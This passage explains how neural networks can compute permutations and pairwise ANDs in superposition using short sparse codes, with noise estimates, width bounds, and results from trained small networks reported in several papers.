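The method is easiest to follow for a permutation, where the layer only has to reorder its m features. Each feature gets a random code of about log m neurons, and the layer's state has a 1 on every neuron in an active feature's code.

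The layer first decompresses this state by averaging, for each feature, the neurons in its code. The average is 1 for an active feature and usually 0 for an inactive one, but it is about 1/log m if the inactive feature's code shares a neuron with an active feature's code. The layer then moves each average to its new position and compresses the result, so that each neuron adds up the averages of all the features whose new codes contain it. Finally, a cut-off turns sums below 1/4 into 0 and sums above 3/4 into 1, so the next layer starts from an exact code.

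The network can decompress without a neuron for each of the m readings, because every step before the cut-off is linear. We can multiply the matrices together in advance and keep a single d-by-d matrix. The running network then never computes the m readings, so it cannot remove the errors at once by applying a cut-off to each one. Li and colleagues need a stored vector of only about s·log m entries because each of their ANDs has its own threshold unit.

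The noise on a neuron comes from inactive features that do not read 0. Suppose one feature is active. A neuron adds up about m·log m/d readings. Each is nonzero with probability about log² m/d, and a nonzero one is about 1/log m. The average noise is therefore

(m·log m/d) × (log² m/d) × (1/log m) = m·log² m/d².

This stays below 1/4 if d is a large enough multiple of √m·log m.

That multiple is large. By a rough independent estimate, a million features with at most two active at once need about 900,000 neurons to keep the noise below 1/4 on every neuron for every input, so there is hardly any superposition. However, the noise in this code is never negative, so a cut-off just below 1 would also work and would reduce the width to about 120,000 neurons. The counting bound for 1-bit weights is 4,300.

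### Output channels

To compute ANDs, Adler and Shavit give each output a random set of about log m' neurons, called its output channel. The first matrix decompresses the inputs and sends both features of a pair to every neuron in that pair's channel. With a bias of −1, each of these neurons computes the AND. The second matrix averages over each channel to get the ANDs and compresses them into a fresh random code. A cut-off then removes the noise.

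If t outputs use the same feature, the layer sends it to t channels, or about t·log m' neurons. Two active features that are not a pair on the list still share about (t·log m')²/d neurons by chance, and these neurons fire when they should not. For t = m'^(1/4), that is about log m' neurons, as many as in a whole channel. The network can tolerate this because these neurons are scattered over many channels, and the noise that reaches the new code is again about m'·log² m'/d². For much larger t, too many neurons fire.

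The construction therefore distinguishes light features, which at most m'^(1/4) outputs use, from heavy ones. With 10⁸ outputs, the dividing line is at 100. Separate blocks of neurons handle the different kinds of pairs:

- Pairs of light features use output channels.
- Pairs of heavy features use random subsets of the neurons, as in Hänni and colleagues' universal AND. The subsets are much larger than channels, but there can be at most about 2·m'^(3/4) heavy features, so the noise stays manageable.
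- For most mixed pairs, the heavy feature has a random subset, and the layer sends its light partners to random parts of that subset.

The last method fails for a feature that more than √m' outputs use, because too many light features would share its subset. Such a feature instead gets a constant fraction of the neurons in a separate block for features of this kind. If two of these features are active, much of the block fires, and an extra neuron detects this and sets all the block's outputs to zero. This causes no errors when only two features are active, because no mixed pair can then be true, and the block for heavy pairs computes the AND of the two.

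A random draw of the codes can fail, but one can test every pair of active features and redraw the codes if any answer is wrong. The finished network is exact on all allowed inputs, so any number of these networks can run in sequence without errors building up. Such a sequence can also compute larger ANDs from pairwise ones. For example, an AND of eight features takes three rounds.

### Why nearly d² and not d^(3/2)?

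In this way, d neurons can compute about d²/log² d features, while the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues reach about d^(3/2). Short codes don't cause less interference on average.

When m is much larger than d, Borobia and colleagues' lower bound on the average squared overlap is about 1/d for every code. So no linear readout can have an error much below 1/√d on every feature, even when only one feature is active.

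In a network with d = 10,000 neurons and √d = 100 neurons per feature, two features' codes share about one neuron on average, so the readout of a typical inactive feature is about 0.01 or −0.01. With 20 neurons per feature, the readout is exactly 0 for about 96% of inactive features and 0.05 for the other 4%. The mean squared error is about 0.0001, or 1/d, in both cases.

The difference is in how many readings each neuron adds up. If every feature has A neurons, a neuron adds up about mA/d readings. Each has a mean squared error of about 1/d, so if the signs are random, the total noise has a mean square of about mA/d². With A = √d, this stays below 1 until m reaches d^(3/2). With A = log m, it stays below 1 until m reaches d²/log m. (Adler and Shavit's codes have no signs, so their errors add up instead of partly cancelling. This costs another factor of log m.)

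The earlier calculation favoured √d neurons per feature because Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layer has to allow for the worst possible error on every reading at once. In Adler and Shavit's network, each layer starts from an exact code, so errors come only from shared neurons and affect few features.

The exponents are misleading at realistic widths. With 20 neurons per feature and no signs, the limit is about d²/400 features, which exceeds d^(3/2) only above 160,000 neurons. At 10,000 neurons, a million features would cause an average noise of 4 with these short codes and a typical noise of about 1 with the longer signed ones.

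The better exponent does not come from requiring exact answers, which supports Shi and colleagues' warning about the type of readout. Even without a cut-off, one can read the features in Adler and Shavit's codes with an error of about 1/log m per shared neuron, which is small for large m.

The size of the error allowed on every feature matters more. If each feature uses A neurons and the readout averages over them, a single shared neuron causes an error of 1/A. Keeping all errors near the floor of 1/√d therefore takes about √d neurons per feature, which limits m to about d^(3/2) by the noise count above. If the error only has to stay below some constant, each feature can use far fewer neurons.

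### More active features

The construction so far fails when three features are active. If two of them are very heavily used and the third is light, the detector sets the mixed outputs to zero even though some of them may be true.

Adler and Shavit solve this with many copies of the network. The copies are grouped in twos, and each feature is randomly assigned to one copy in each group. When s features are active, a given pair of them lands in the same copy without the others with probability 1/2^(s−1), which is 1/512 for s = 10. Copies with too many active features output zeros, and the network combines the answers from the rest. About s·2^s·log m copies are enough for every pair in every set of s features to be separated from the rest of the set in some copy, so the width grows by that factor.

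The factor of 2^s can easily outweigh the better exponent on m. Ignoring constants and logarithms, computing m chosen pairs with s active features takes about √m·s·2^s neurons, compared with m^(2/3)·s² for a circuit of width m in Hänni and colleagues' construction. With five active features, the first figure is smaller only when m is above about 70,000. With ten, m must be above about 10¹².

Most of the construction does not need the copies. Adler and Shavit note that most of its parts work for any constant number of active features, and the main exception is the detector. In a permutation, for example, s active features multiply the average noise only by s, and a width √s times larger compensates. Lists in which no feature belongs to more than √m' pairs might therefore need far fewer neurons than the general formula gives.

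The link to the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture suggests that some limit on s may still be unavoidable. The construction loses its advantage as s grows. For example, with a million outputs and ten active features, √m'·2^s exceeds a million. But the conjecture doesn't imply that the factor 2^s is necessary, because the link concerns a single layer and inputs with no sparsity, while the construction uses several layers.

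### Does training find such circuits?

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found output channels in small trained networks. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output, which should be active if at least one of eight ANDs is true, each of a separate pair of inputs. After training, the neurons that raised the output had almost identical weights for the two inputs of each pair, as output channels require. One pair had a channel of six neurons, and one neuron belonged to the channels of four pairs. Neurons that lowered the output tended to respond when only one input of a pair was active.

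This network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it did not need superposition. Adler and colleagues then trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons on between 2 and 64 ANDs of four features each. Errors began roughly when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. A channel neuron needs positive weights for all four features, but only about half of each neuron's weights are positive, and only about half of the neurons raise the output. With 32 neurons and 32 ANDs, this allows about two channel neurons per AND, which matches the trained networks. Training thus produced the mechanism, but Adler and colleagues say that these networks did not really achieve superposition. Networks trained on ANDs of fewer features could compute many more ANDs.

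Training produced a quite different solution for the universal AND. The main network in *Compressed Computation* had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs. Each neuron's input weights took two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, so every neuron contributed to every AND.

For a given pair of features, the neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and both features active, neurons with two positive weights output 0.25 and all others output 0. Adding the average outputs of the two same-sign classes and subtracting those of the two mixed-sign classes gives 0.25 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, apart from noise caused by other active features.

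The paper estimates that the variance of this noise is of order s²/d, compared with s/(√d·log² m) for Hänni and colleagues' random subsets. The dense circuit is therefore less noisy when few features are active. Training produced the dense circuit even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. However, this network had separate inputs and outputs and plenty of parameters, so it was not under the constraints that make short codes useful.

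The most disputed example comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). A network with 50 neurons has to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero while the active ones lie between −1 and 1. A naive solution computes 50 of these functions exactly and ignores the rest. Ignoring an active input gives a mean squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

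Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. A connection around the neurons passed the inputs through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly, so the neurons in effect had to learn ReLU(x) plus a small mixture of the other inputs. Without this mixing term, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level.

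In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the connection and changed the loss. The network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest when trained on the usual squared error, but when trained on the fourth power of the error it computed all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than the naive solution's. Squared error counts one error of 1 the same as a hundred errors of 0.1, whereas the fourth power counts the single large error a hundred times more. Other exponents above 2 also led to shared neurons.

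The learned circuit was a sparse code. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons, the second feature always became the strongest output. A hand-designed code with five neurons per feature came within about 12% of the trained network's loss, so the exact choice of neurons hardly matters.

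They compare the result to Hänni and colleagues' sparse codes, but a single network size cannot show how code length grows. With d = 50 neurons and m = 100 features, √d is 7.1 and log₂ m is 6.6. Training networks on the same task at several much larger widths could distinguish √d growth from log₂ m growth.

Borobia and colleagues compared several widths, but they measured how many features can be active before a weighted sum and a cut-off can no longer identify every feature. Their networks had 50 to 400 neurons and, in the main experiment, twice as many features. Codes trained with squared error supported at most one active feature. Codes trained with the fourth power of the error supported 4 at a width of 50 and 10 at a width of 400. But untrained random codes supported 3 and 8 at the same widths, and by a finer measure, the advantage of training shrank from 42% to 18%. The largest of these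 networks had 800 features, far below d²/log d, which is about 27,000 for d = 400 neurons.
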